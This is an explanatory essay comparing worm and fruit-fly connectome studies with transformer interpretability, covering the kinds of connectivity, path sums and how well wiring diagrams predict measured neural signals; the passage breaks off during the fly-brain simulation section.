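# Wiring diagrams and function: what connectomics shows about inferring transformer circuits from weights or from behaviour

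## Three meanings of connectivity, in brains and in transformers

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Biologists published the first one in 1986, for the 302 neurons of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 2023 the FlyWire consortium completed a map of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Such maps sharpen the old question of what anyone can predict about a network from its complete wiring diagram, without watching it run.

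Neuroscientists still disagree about how much a connectome can explain, even though the fly map is finished. Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the question at Columbia University in 2012, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*. Seung argued that a connectome could reveal the computations behind perception and memory. Movshon replied that a person who knew every connection would still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

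The same question has come up for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes and which of its parts do each computation. A circuit is a set of parts that together do an identifiable job. Anyone with a copy of the model can look up the exact value of every weight (connection strength), so these researchers start with a better wiring diagram than any biologist has. It remains unclear how many circuits they can read from the weights alone and how many they can find only by running the model and interfering with it.

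### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists use the word "connected" in three ways, which causes some of the confusion. Sporns (2007), in *Brain connectivity*, credits the distinction to a 1994 paper by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, meaning which units are directly linked and how strongly. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between two units' activity, such as a correlation, whether or not they are directly linked. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one unit on another.

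The three kinds of connectivity produce different matrices. A structural matrix is directed and sparse. In the fly's, most entries are zero because most pairs of neurons never touch. A functional matrix is full and symmetric, since A correlates with B as much as B does with A. An effective matrix is also full, but it need not be symmetric, because A can influence B without B influencing A.

Researchers draw the line between functional and effective connectivity in different places. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, treat Granger causality as functional, even though it uses the order of events in time. X "Granger-causes" Y if X's past improves predictions of Y's future beyond what Y's own past allows. Sporns lists the same technique among the ways to estimate effective connectivity. For Friston, Moran and Seth,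 effective connectivity requires an explicit model of causes, with coupling parameters that the researcher fits to recordings. Sporns also allows a more direct method, which is to perturb the system and see what changes.

In the worm literature, "functionally connected" can refer to a causal effect. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. In their 2022 preprint, they call a pair "functionally connected" if the second neuron responds reliably when the first is stimulated. They explain that these are effective connections, because the signal may have taken any path through the network, and acknowledge that the same term is also, confusingly, used for correlations. From here on, "functional" refers only to correlations, and "effective" refers to the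 total causal influence over all paths, as measured by intervention.

### What a connectome records and what it omits

A connectome made with an electron microscope records which neurons contact which others, in which direction and at how many synapses. Modellers often use the synapse count as a stand-in for the strength of a connection. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn in *Connectomes* that counts do not translate directly into functional weights. They consider connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

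The most basic thing a wiring diagram omits is the sign of each connection, because anatomy does not always reveal whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. Some neurons can do both. Randi and colleagues point out that starburst amacrine cells in the retina release both GABA and acetylcholine, which typically have opposite effects. People who simulate the fly brain fill this gap with predictions of which transmitter each neuron uses. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an individual synapse is or whether it works at all. In the circuit that tracks the fly's heading, many connections exist anatomically, but only a subset of them operate, and plasticity determines which.

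A static map also omits timescales. Signals take time to travel, and *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (Papo and Buldú, 2025) reviews evidence that these delays shape the brain's rhythms, sometimes more than the layout of the connections does. Neurons also differ in excitability (how readily they fire for a given input), but many network models treat them as identical points that add up their inputs. Papo and Buldú object that even one cell can be more complicated than a point, since the end branches of a pyramidal neuron's dendrites behave as separate non-linear units.

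Neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing peptides and other molecules that diffuse to cells the neurons do not touch. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* lists this "volume transmission" among the things that electron microscopy does not characterise. Some of these molecules strengthen or weaken whole sets of synapses, so one wiring diagram contains several possible circuits, and which one operates depends on the molecules present at the time. Fly connectomes also omit electrical synapses, which are channels that join the interiors of two cells, though the worm's connectome includes them.

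Almost none of the obstacles on this list apply to a transformer. Its weights have signs and exact values, and no chemicals diffuse around them. The weights are hard to interpret for other reasons, and understanding those reasons requires knowing the transformer's components.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a form meant for reverse engineering. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which starts a running sum called the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" by adding its result back in, so the stream at any depth equals the original embedding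 plus the outputs of all earlier layers. An unembedding matrix converts the final sum into logits.

The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from one position to another. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately; it contains neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the stream and passes it through a non-linear function. If x_j is the stream at position j, the output of a head at position i is

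W_O W_V (A_i1 x_1 + A_i2 x_2 + …).

The product W_O W_V determines what information the head moves and how it writes that information. The attention pattern, with entries A_ij, determines how much comes from each position. The head computes this pattern for each text using two other weight matrices.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, any component can directly affect any later one. Multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later component's input matrix gives the size of that direct effect, however many layers separate them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and they are the nearest thing a transformer has to a synapse between two distant components.

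A single neuron is often a poor unit to label, though, because it responds to many unrelated things. Interpretability researchers look instead for features, which are directions in a model's activations that each represent one interpretable property, such as "this text is in Chinese". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. The residual stream has even less room. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, by Elhage and colleagues' count, a hundred times more neurons have written to the stream than it has dimensions. Virtual weights between features have to share that space. This produces interference weights, which are irrelevant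 or harmful to the model's behaviour and which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

Researchers commonly intervene on transformers in two ways. In ablation, they remove a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and measure the effect on the model's answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then repeat the first run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

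*A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous position paper on borrowing tools from network neuroscience, matches these measurements to the three kinds of connectivity:

| Connectivity | In a brain | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | synapses and their counts | weights, including virtual weights |
| Functional | correlations between recorded activities | correlations between activations |
| Effective | responses when an experimenter stimulates or silences a neuron | effects of ablation and activation patching |

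The paper contains no experiments, and it qualifies the match between brains and transformers. A transformer can be represented by many different graphs, so a claim about its connectivity means little until the researcher specifies which components are the nodes, which prompts the model ran on and how they converted effects into edges. Claims about structural connectivity don't require specifying the prompts, because the weights are the same for every prompt.

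### From wires to influence in a linear network

In a linear network the wiring fixes the influences completely, which makes it a good place to see how the two differ. Let x be the list of activities, u the input that each unit receives from outside, and W the matrix of weights, with W_ij the weight from unit j to unit i. If each unit simply adds up what arrives, then

x = Wx + u, so (I − W)x = u, and x = (I − W)⁻¹u.

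Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse expands into a series:

(I − W)⁻¹ = I + W + W² + W³ + …

Each entry of W² adds up the two-step paths from one unit to another, with each path counted as the product of its weights. W³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The influence of j on i is therefore a sum over every path from j to i. In a network without loops, the series ends at the longest path. Brains have many loops, so the sum converges only if the feedback is weak enough (every eigenvalue of W must be smaller than 1 in absolute value).

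Elhage and colleagues apply the same idea to a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs. They expand the product of its layers into a sum of end-to-end paths, with one going directly from embedding to unembedding and one through each head.

Suppose unit A drives unit B with weight 0.5, and B drives unit C with weight 0.8. The wiring diagram has a zero for A to C because no wire runs directly between them, but A still influences C through B, with strength 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

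If A also has a direct wire to C with weight −0.4, that wire cancels the path through B (0.4 − 0.4 = 0), and an experimenter who stimulates A sees no change in C. If the experimenter silences B first, stimulating A affects C with weight −0.4. So a null result from an intervention does not show that no wire exists.

In feed-forward inhibition, a common arrangement in brains, one cell excites a second directly and also inhibits it through a third. *Impact of Network Structure and Cellular Response on Spike Time Correlations* breaks the resulting correlation down into contributions from the parts of the circuit. Turner and colleagues found two inputs that nearly cancel in their one-layer transformer. One feature receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention. When they plotted one input against the other, the slope was −0.993, so the two add up to a roughly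 constant value. The largest positive weights on the direct path come from positions, and someone relying on those weights would wrongly conclude that position switches the feature on.

Two units can also correlate because they share an input, even if neither influences the other. Suppose A drives B with weight 0.5 and C with weight 0.8, there is no wire between B and C, and each unit has its own independent noise with variance 1. The variance of B is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25, that of C is 0.8² + 1 = 1.64, and their covariance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Their correlation is therefore 0.4/√(1.25 × 1.64), or about 0.28, but stimulating B has no effect on C. In the earlier chain from A through B to C, with the same noise, A does influence C, and their correlation is about 0.30, so these two correlations alone can't distinguish a real influence from a shared input.

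The general formula for the covariances is (I − W)⁻¹ D (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹, where D holds the noise variances and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. In *How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks*, Pernice, Staude and colleagues (2011) expand the covariance matrix of such a network as a power series to work out how particular wiring motifs contribute. An indirect path between neurons can have either sign, so even two excitatory neurons may correlate negatively, as *Global organization of neuronal activity only requires unstructured local connectivity* explains.

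Couplings can sometimes be inferred from correlations. *Scalability of Asynchronous Networks Is Limited by One-to-One Mapping between Effective Connectivity and Correlations* shows that, under certain conditions, the correlations determine the couplings uniquely. But an unrecorded common driver can still make the inference wrong. Friston and colleagues describe a study of anaesthesia in which a model with a hidden source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, performed better than models built only from the recorded cortical signals. In a transformer, researchers can record every activation.

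### Why influence depends on the input

Real neurons and transformers are not linear. Suppose B in the chain outputs max(0, 0.5A + b), where b is the rest of B's input, so that B passes on positive sums and otherwise stays at zero. With b = 1, raising A from 0 to 1 raises C by 0.4, as before. With the same wires but b = −1, the same change in A leaves B at zero, so C does not change.

For small changes, we can still sum over paths if we first multiply the weights into each unit by the slope of that unit's response at its current activity. These slopes depend on the input, so the influences do too. If we add the −0.4 wire again, A's influence on C cancels only while B is active. When B is off, A lowers C's activity. In models of spiking neurons, the slope likewise depends on the mean and variance of the neuron's input.

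The size of the intervention also matters. Leaving out the −0.4 wire, with b = −1 and A at 0, a tiny increase in A has no effect on C, but raising A to 4 raises B to 1 and C by 0.8. *A Path Already Walked* therefore distinguishes patching, which estimates the effect of a finite change, from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives, which gives only the sensitivity to an infinitesimal one. The Jacobian takes less compute, and the paper treats it as a proxy for effective connectivity but not as an intervention.

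Attention makes a transformer's influences depend on the input even more directly, because the model computes the strength of the link between two positions, A_ij, from the text. Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by studying one prompt at a time. They replace the MLP neurons with interpretable features, then hold fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors that the model uses to normalise the stream. The direct effect of one feature on the input to another is then linear, equal to the source feature's activation times a virtual weight. Indirect effects run along multi-step paths, as in the small networks above. The resulting graph describes a single prompt and leaves out any influence a feature has by changing where the heads attend.

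## The worm C. elegans: a complete wiring diagram against measured signals

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is the first animal for which researchers have both a complete wiring diagram and a measured map of how neurons throughout the head affect one another. The two are unusually easy to compare because every worm has the same 302 identifiable neurons, connected in much the same way. Researchers can therefore pool recordings from many worms and compare them with a single diagram.

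### From the 1986 map to whole-brain recordings

When the first map of the worm's wiring appeared in 1986, many scientists hailed it as a blueprint for the flow of signals in the brain, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. As late as 2011, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* described a major gap in the map in the ventral cord, the nerve bundle along the worm's underside. It also criticized earlier attempts to complete the map for assuming without justification that some neurons were representative of others. Newer maps cover both adult sexes and include the muscles, but the functions of many neurons are still unknown, according to Emmons (2024), *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*.

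For decades it was hard to check the map against whole-brain activity, because researchers could see hundreds of cells light up under a microscope but couldn't tell which cell was which. Yemini, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroPAL*, solved this by engineering a worm whose neurons carry a fixed pattern of fluorescent colours that lets a person identify every cell. The colours leave the green channel free for a calcium indicator, a protein that brightens when its neuron is active.

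Once researchers could identify the neurons by name, they compared the recordings with the connectome and found no correlation. An independent team replicated the result a year later. Yemini told The Transmitter that the finding was very controversial, with some colleagues unable to believe it and others seeing nothing odd in hardware and software being different.

This result counts less against the wiring diagram than it might seem to, because indirect paths and shared inputs can produce correlations between unconnected neurons, as they did in the small linear networks of the previous section. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* reviews recordings in which some coarser features of the wiring, highly connected "hub" neurons and non-local wiring, were associated with the brain-wide pattern of correlations, and in which inhibiting several hubs disrupted that pattern.

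Recordings of spontaneous activity also provide no information about the connections of neurons that happen to stay silent, so Randi and colleagues activated the neurons directly.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi and colleagues bred worms in which every neuron carried a light-sensitive protein for activating it and a calcium indicator for recording it, along with the NeuroPAL colours. They immobilised each awake worm under a microscope. Every 30 seconds, a laser focused to a spot about the size of one neuron activated a single cell for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while the microscope recorded the other neurons in the head. The pulses produced calcium responses about as large as natural responses to odours. Sessions lasted up to 40 minutes, and the team recorded 113 worms.

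The published paper covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. The team observed each pair between one and 59 times. To test whether the second neuron in a pair responded when the first was stimulated, they compared its activity with control recordings made without stimulation. They used a threshold of q < 0.05, meaning that at most about one in 20 of the accepted pairs should be false positives. They found effective connections, which aren't necessarily direct, in 1,310 pairs, or 6%. (The 2022 preprint has 1,314 of 23,427.)

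A pair that misses the threshold may still be connected. Randi and colleagues ran a separate test for the absence of a response, which a pair passes only if its activity after stimulation is reliably close to the control recordings. They acknowledge that their cutoff for closeness was arbitrary. Many pairs pass neither test, so the 6% counts only pairs with strong evidence of an influence, and the true share is probably higher. Inhibition, which made up 11% of the connections, is probably undercounted too, because a calcium indicator can reveal it only in a neuron that was already active.

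The responses were clearly related to the wiring. Directly wired neurons were more likely to respond to one another than neurons two steps apart, and the likelihood fell further as the path lengthened. The shortest anatomical path between functionally connected neurons averaged 2.1 steps. That is consistent with signals passing through intermediate neurons, but it does little to rule out signals that bypass the wires. The team counted two neurons as wired if any of four mapped worms had even one synaptic contact between them, a generous criterion under which any neuron can reach any other in four steps or fewer.

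A large fraction of directly wired pairs also passed the test for having no effective connection, which is harder to reconcile with the diagram. Some of those synapses may be silent or too weak to detect. Others may work normally while a second path cancels their effect, as in the three-neuron example with the −0.4 wire. A stimulation experiment on an intact network cannot distinguish these cases.

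The responses also varied a great deal. In the same pair, the second neuron might respond on one trial and not on the next, and sometimes the sign of the response changed. Part of this variation arose because the stimulated neuron did not always react equally strongly to the laser. Randi and colleagues removed that part by computing a "kernel" for each trial, a function that converts the first neuron's activity over time into the second's, but the kernels varied too. The team suspects that the worm's internal state, its recent history and differences between individuals contribute. *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity* likewise describes relations between worm neurons that shift within a recording, sometimes with no obvious change in the neurons' activity.

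### Predicting the responses from anatomy

To compare the synapse counts with these measurements, Randi and colleagues built a simulation to find what the wiring diagram predicts once signals have travelled along every path.

They took the strength of each connection from its synapse count, averaged over three adult worms and one in the last larval stage. They inferred its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene expression, which indicates which transmitters a neuron makes and which receptors its target has. Where the sign was ambiguous, they assumed excitation. They then used differential equations to model how voltage spreads through chemical and electrical synapses, with time constants and other parameters common in worm models. They injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and noted the peak voltage change, ΔV, in each of the others. They used no recordings of neural activity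 to make these predictions, so the simulation is a fair test of what anatomy and gene expression alone can predict.

It got something right. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured responses than the rest, and the difference was far beyond chance (P = 10⁻⁸⁸). With more than 20,000 pairs, though, even a weak relationship can give a minuscule P value. To see how well the predictions matched pair by pair, the team fitted a straight line,

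measured response = m × ΔV,

and computed R², which would be 1 for a perfect match. It came out below zero.

A negative R² looks like a mistake to anyone who remembers R² as the square of a correlation. The general definition is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the line) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the mean every time).

An ordinary regression line can always fit at least as well as the mean, because it can lie flat at the mean's height. The line here has no intercept, so it must predict zero wherever the simulation does. For example, three pairs might have predicted responses of 0, 0 and 1 and measured responses of 1, 3 and 2. The best slope is m = 2, which fits the third pair exactly but misses the first two by 1 and 3, for a total squared error of 10. The mean, 2, has a total squared error of only 2, so R² is 1 − 10/2 = −4, whereas a line with an intercept would have an R²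 of 0.

Similarly, many of the worm's neurons responded strongly when the simulation predicted almost no response. So the negative score means that, however they were rescaled, the predictions were no more accurate than guessing the average response for every pair of neurons, not that they were inversely related to the measured responses.

An obvious possible explanation for the mismatch was that connections had been assigned the wrong signs or strengths. The neuron AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through the transmitter glutamate, yet it excites AIY because it also releases peptides. (Worm neurons have short code names, and a final L or R marks the left or right member of a pair.) Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the sign and strength of every connection in the diagram to the data, without allowing any new connections. According to their preprint, they simplified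 the fitting by assuming the network was linear and at steady state, then dropped that assumption when they compared the result with the measurements. The agreement improved but remained poor.

The team also tried to predict the correlations in spontaneous activity, which they recorded in separate worms without the light-sensitive protein. Synapse counts alone predicted them poorly, as in 2021. The anatomical simulation did somewhat better because it includes indirect paths, and the measured kernels did best. The kernels' advantage was largest when the researchers drove only six chosen neurons in the simulation rather than all of them. In this report's terms, effective connectivity predicted functional connectivity better than structural connectivity did. This would be expected if the stimulation experiments captured strengths, delays and signals that the diagram leaves out.

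### Signals that bypass the synapses

If the best signs and strengths still gave poor predictions, perhaps the diagram was missing some connections. The obvious candidates were those made by peptides and the other diffusing molecules that neurons release from small packets called dense-core vesicles. In 2023 other researchers published a "wireless" connectome of the worm, in which neurons have on average more peptide connections than synaptic ones. This map shows which neurons could signal to which others, but only an experiment can show whether a peptide sets off activity in the receiving neuron within seconds.

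Randi and colleagues repeated their experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene for a protein that helps dense-core vesicles release their contents. The mutation should not affect ordinary synapses. Many of the effective connections survived in these worms, though a smaller proportion of pairs were connected than in normal worms. The anatomical predictions also fitted the mutants better than normal worms, as expected if the mutation removed signals that the diagram lacks. But the fit was still poor, so missing peptides can't fully explain why the simulation failed.

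The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing wires. The simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants their responses shrank or disappeared. The shortest wired routes from RID to these cells take two or three steps, and each depends on a single-contact synapse found in only one of the four mapped worms. All three types also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. RID was too dim for the team to track its activity reliably, so they included trials in which they could not confirm that the laser had activated it. This weakness would tend to hide responses rather than create them, and it would not explain why responses were weaker in the mutants.

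To find more such cases, the team searched for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but passed the test for no functional connection in the mutants, and found 53. One pair runs from M3L, in the worm's feeding organ, to URYVL, which it does not contact. Another runs from AVDR to its left-right counterpart AVDL, although three of the four mapped worms have no wire between them and the fourth has only a very weak one. Signals within the 53 pairs were about as fast as signals within functionally connected pairs in general. Peptides here therefore seem to carry fast signals, a role usually attributed to ordinary transmitters, as well as slowly adjusting how excitable neurons are.

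Randi and colleagues regard 53 as a lower bound, because the search misses any pair that signals both through synapses and outside them. Some of the 53 may also not be real. At the threshold the team used, up to about 65 of the 1,310 connections could be false positives, and a false positive in normal worms would naturally be absent in the mutants, which is the pattern the search selects for. Most of the 53 pairs have a matching peptide and receptor, but the wireless connectome is so dense that many unrelated pairs would have one too. The evidence is stronger for individual cases such as RID and AVDR than for the list as a whole. Even a genuine pair may depend on a chain that includes a synapse, since breaking one link of a mixed chain is enough to stop the signal.

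### Modules and hubs

A wiring diagram might still help predict the large-scale organisation of signalling, even if it doesn't predict signals between individual pairs of neurons. Network scientists often describe a brain by its modules (groups of neurons with similar patterns of connection) and its hubs, and tend to assume that these features of the wiring carry over to its activity. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues tested this in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; accepted by *PRX Life* in 2025) by applying the same analysis to the anatomical map and the stimulation map.

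Both maps cover the same 188 neurons in the head. The anatomical map has 3,250 directed links and the signalling map has 1,151, fewer than the 1,310 in the original paper. Dvali and colleagues ignored link strengths and used a stochastic block model, a statistical method that sorts neurons into groups so that a neuron's group predicts its links as well as possible. It divided the anatomical map into 20 modules and the signalling map into six.

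The two divisions barely match. Their agreement was 0.105 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance. It fell to 0.002 when the researchers forced both maps into six modules, and to 0.014 with 20. The mismatch persisted under stricter and looser definitions of a link, including versions in which both maps were equally dense.

The exception is the pharynx, the muscular organ with which the worm feeds. Its 20 neurons form one anatomical module, and 15 of them belong to a signalling module of 17 neurons. Only two synaptic connections join the pharynx to the rest of the nervous system, so its separation is easy to see in the wiring. The match is still imperfect, because the pharyngeal neurons have many more effective connections with the rest of the head than expected from the wiring.

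The two maps also have different hubs. In the signalling map, 16 neurons with 25 or more links form a "rich club", meaning that they also connect densely with one another. The anatomical map has a rich club too, but the only neurons in both are AVEL and AVER, a pair that helps drive backward crawling. Across all neurons, the correlation between the number of anatomical links and the number of signalling links was only 0.22.

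I would trust the hub result less than the modules.

Neurons that the experimenters observed more often tended to have more signalling links. The correlation was 0.71, so about half of the variation in the number of links is associated with sampling effort. Dvali and colleagues reply that the hubs have more links than sampling would predict, and that some frequently observed neurons are not hubs.

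The anatomical and signalling maps could differ even if every signal travels along a wire. If neuron A connects to B and B connects to C, the anatomical map has two links, but the signalling map has three because A also affects C through B. Across 188 neurons with loops, these indirect links could easily rearrange the modules. Dvali and colleagues list such multi-step signalling among the likely causes of the mismatch, together with peptides and synapses that do not work, but their analysis does not separate the three. It does show that modules and hubs read off a connectome are usually not units of signalling, except where the wiring is as lopsided as it is around the pharynx.

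The modules in a wiring diagram may still be meaningful. Emmons divided a larger connectome, which covers the whole animal and its muscles, into 10 communities and matched them to broad categories of behaviour. Dvali and colleagues also found that particular types of neuron were concentrated in particular modules in both maps.

### A model restricted to real synapses

Up to this point the diagram has a poor record. Then members of the same laboratory reported a model that follows the diagram strictly and predicts the stimulation responses very well. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, used a noisy linear dynamical system. In its general form, such a model is

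x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise,

where x(t) lists the activity of all neurons at time t, u(t) is the stimulation, B determines how the stimulation enters, and A holds the weights between neurons. The connectome enters through A. Wherever the worm has no synapse, the weight is zero and stays zero. By Dvali and colleagues' count of links, a rule of this kind removes about nine in ten of the possible weights between head neurons. The fitting procedure chooses the remaining ones, signs included, to match recordings from the stimulation experiments.

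Creamer and colleagues then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the responses with those of worms left out of the fitting. The model matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. This score includes neurons with no direct wire from the stimulated cell. Signals can reach those neurons through intermediate ones, because under a constant input a stable model of this kind settles at (I − A)⁻¹Bu, the sum over paths from the previous section. The model also predicted the activity of withheld neurons from that of the others.

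Creamer and colleagues tested whether the model's many adjustable weights would let it fit the data with any wiring diagram. They shuffled the connectome, keeping the number of connections but changing their locations, and fitted the model again. It did much worse, so the locations of the real synapses contain information about how signals travel that fitting alone cannot replace.

Allowing connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the predictions. Peptides may still matter, because every extra weight has to be estimated from noisy recordings, and including a real but weak connection may add more error than it removes. Creamer told The Transmitter that signalling outside synapses might be very important for an individual connection even if it does not account for most communication, and that variation between worms could lead the model to underestimate it. Leifer, who led the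 work on all three papers, thinks that "most signaling is happening along the wires."

*A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) also combines wiring with recordings, but it models a smaller part of the worm in more detail. It covers a core group of premotor neurons, which receive input from more than a hundred sensory neurons and interneurons. The modellers took the wiring from the connectome and derived the physiological parameters from whole-brain imaging and electrical recordings. The simulated neurons switch between forward and backward crawling seemingly at random, much as the real ones do. In the published version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the modellers also stimulated the core neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' map.

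### Whether the results conflict

The same wiring diagram, tested against much the same experiments, gave an R² below zero in 2023 and 92% of the attainable score a year later. The comparisons differ in where the weights came from and in what counted as success:

| Comparison | Source of signs and strengths | What it had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemini and colleagues | Synapse counts | Correlations in spontaneous activity | No correlation |
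| Randi and colleagues, from anatomy | Synapse counts and gene expression | Responses to stimulation, pair by pair | R² below 0 |
| Randi and colleagues, fitted | Stimulation responses | The same responses | Better, still poor |
| Creamer and colleagues | Recordings with stimulation | Responses in held-out worms | 92% of reproducibility |

The second and fourth rows are compatible because the two studies asked different questions. Randi and colleagues asked whether they could predict the responses before recording any activity, and they could not. Creamer and colleagues asked whether the real connections are enough to carry the signals once the weights have been fitted to recordings, and they mostly are. Similarly, a road map without speed limits or traffic counts predicts journey times poorly, but a model fitted to actual journeys will still do better with the right map than with a scrambled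 one.

The poor result in the third row is harder to explain, because those weights also came from recordings and the connections were again restricted to real ones. One possible reason is the fitting procedure. Randi and colleagues chose their weights for a linear network at steady state and then ran them in a non-linear simulation, where the best weights may differ. Creamer and colleagues fitted and tested the same linear model.

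Differences in scoring could account for much of the remaining gap. R² penalises a model for failing to predict noise. If half of the variance in the measured responses is noise, even a perfect model reaches an R² of only 0.5, but it would get a perfect score on a measure relative to reproducibility. The correction for noise is probably large, because some pairs had only one observation and responses varied from trial to trial. Scoring both fitted models on the same scale would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

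Measuring against reproducibility is reasonable, but any signal that varies with hunger, arousal or the worm's recent history then counts as noise, so a model can omit it without lowering its score. The 92% refers to the part of the response that recurs across worms.

A good score also doesn't show that the model sends its signals along the right paths. Suppose neuron A influences C with strength 0.4 purely through a peptide, and the connectome also has wires from A to B and from B to C that carry no signal. A model restricted to wires can give these two strengths of 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.4, and predict C's response exactly. This is a case of degeneracy, in which different mechanisms produce the same activity. The model would wrongly predict that B responds to A, but if B is noisy or seldom observed, researchers might not notice the error. Every neuron is within four steps of every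 other, so the model has many such indirect paths available.

An experimenter could expose the detour by silencing B and stimulating A again, because the real C would still respond and the model's C would not. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, made the related point to The Transmitter that researchers can't tell where the causality in the model comes from. He suggested testing the model on a part of the worm whose pathways are already fairly well understood, such as the sensory system. Leifer's group plans to use optical sensors to track the peptides themselves after a neuron fires.

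## A whole fly brain simulated from its wiring

A simulation of the worm's wiring diagram, built without any recordings, predicted the responses of individual neurons no better than guessing the average. The same approach has done much better in the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated a brain with more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's, and most of the predictions they checked in living flies were right. Their test was easier, though, because they mostly asked whether a neuron would fire or whether a fly would extend its proboscis (its feeding tube), whereas the worm researchers compared the size of the response in every pair of neurons.

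### From the FlyWire map to a running model

The FlyWire connectome comes from electron-microscope images of a single female's brain. Software traced each neuron from one image slice to the next, and people corrected its mistakes. Other programs located the synapses and predicted from each synapse's appearance which transmitter it releases. Shiu and colleagues used a version with 127,400 corrected neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. The taste neurons were more complete on the left side than on the right, so most of the simulations stimulate only those on the left. The map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the nerve cord that drives the legs and wings.

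The model treats every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest models of a cell that fires spikes. Two equations describe it:

τ_m dv/dt = (v_rest − v) + g

τ_s dg/dt = −g

The voltage v leaks back towards a resting value of −52 mV with a time constant τ_m of 20 ms. The variable g collects input from synapses and decays faster, with τ_s equal to 5 ms. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires a spike, v returns to −52 mV, and the neuron stays unresponsive for 2.2 ms. After a delay of 1.8 ms, the spike changes g in each target neuron by

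Δg = ± 0.275 mV × (number of synapses).

One spike through a connection of 100 excitatory synapses raises the target neuron's g by 27.5 mV, but g decays and v leaks, so v rises by only about 4.3 mV at its peak. The target needs a rise of 7 mV to fire, so it stays silent unless more input arrives within a few milliseconds. A single spike could fire a resting neuron by itself only if the connection had at least about 162 synapses.

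The sign of a connection depends on the neuron that sends it. If the programs attribute more than half of a neuron's output synapses to GABA or glutamate, the model treats the whole neuron as inhibitory. It treats all others as excitatory, including those that release dopamine or serotonin. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

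The model's time constants, voltages and delays came from earlier work on flies. The only free parameter was the 0.275 mV per synapse, chosen so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. Raising or lowering the parameter by 30% reduced the model's overall accuracy only slightly, from 91% to 88% or 85%.

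All the neurons in the model are silent until the experimenter drives some of them with random spikes. Real neurons often fire without a stimulus, and this difference explains several of the model's mistakes.

### Tests on taste and grooming

Driving the sugar neurons activated a tiny part of the simulated brain, from 45 neurons at 10 Hz to 455 at 200 Hz. The active neurons included MN9 and several other motor neurons of the proboscis. Driving the sugar neurons on one side activated the MN9 on the opposite side more strongly than the one on the same side, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food.

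At 100 Hz, MN9 fired in every run with the real connectome. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights, keeping their overall distribution, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They had set the free parameter to make MN9 fire with the real wiring, so that result is not a prediction. The shuffled networks also used the synaptic strength chosen for the real one, and *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) shows that this kind of tuning can favour the real wiring even when wiring has no effect. The control still shows that, at this synaptic strength, a sugar signal needs an organised route to reach MN9. But scrambling a whole brain is a drastic change, so this is an easy test for the real connectome to pass.

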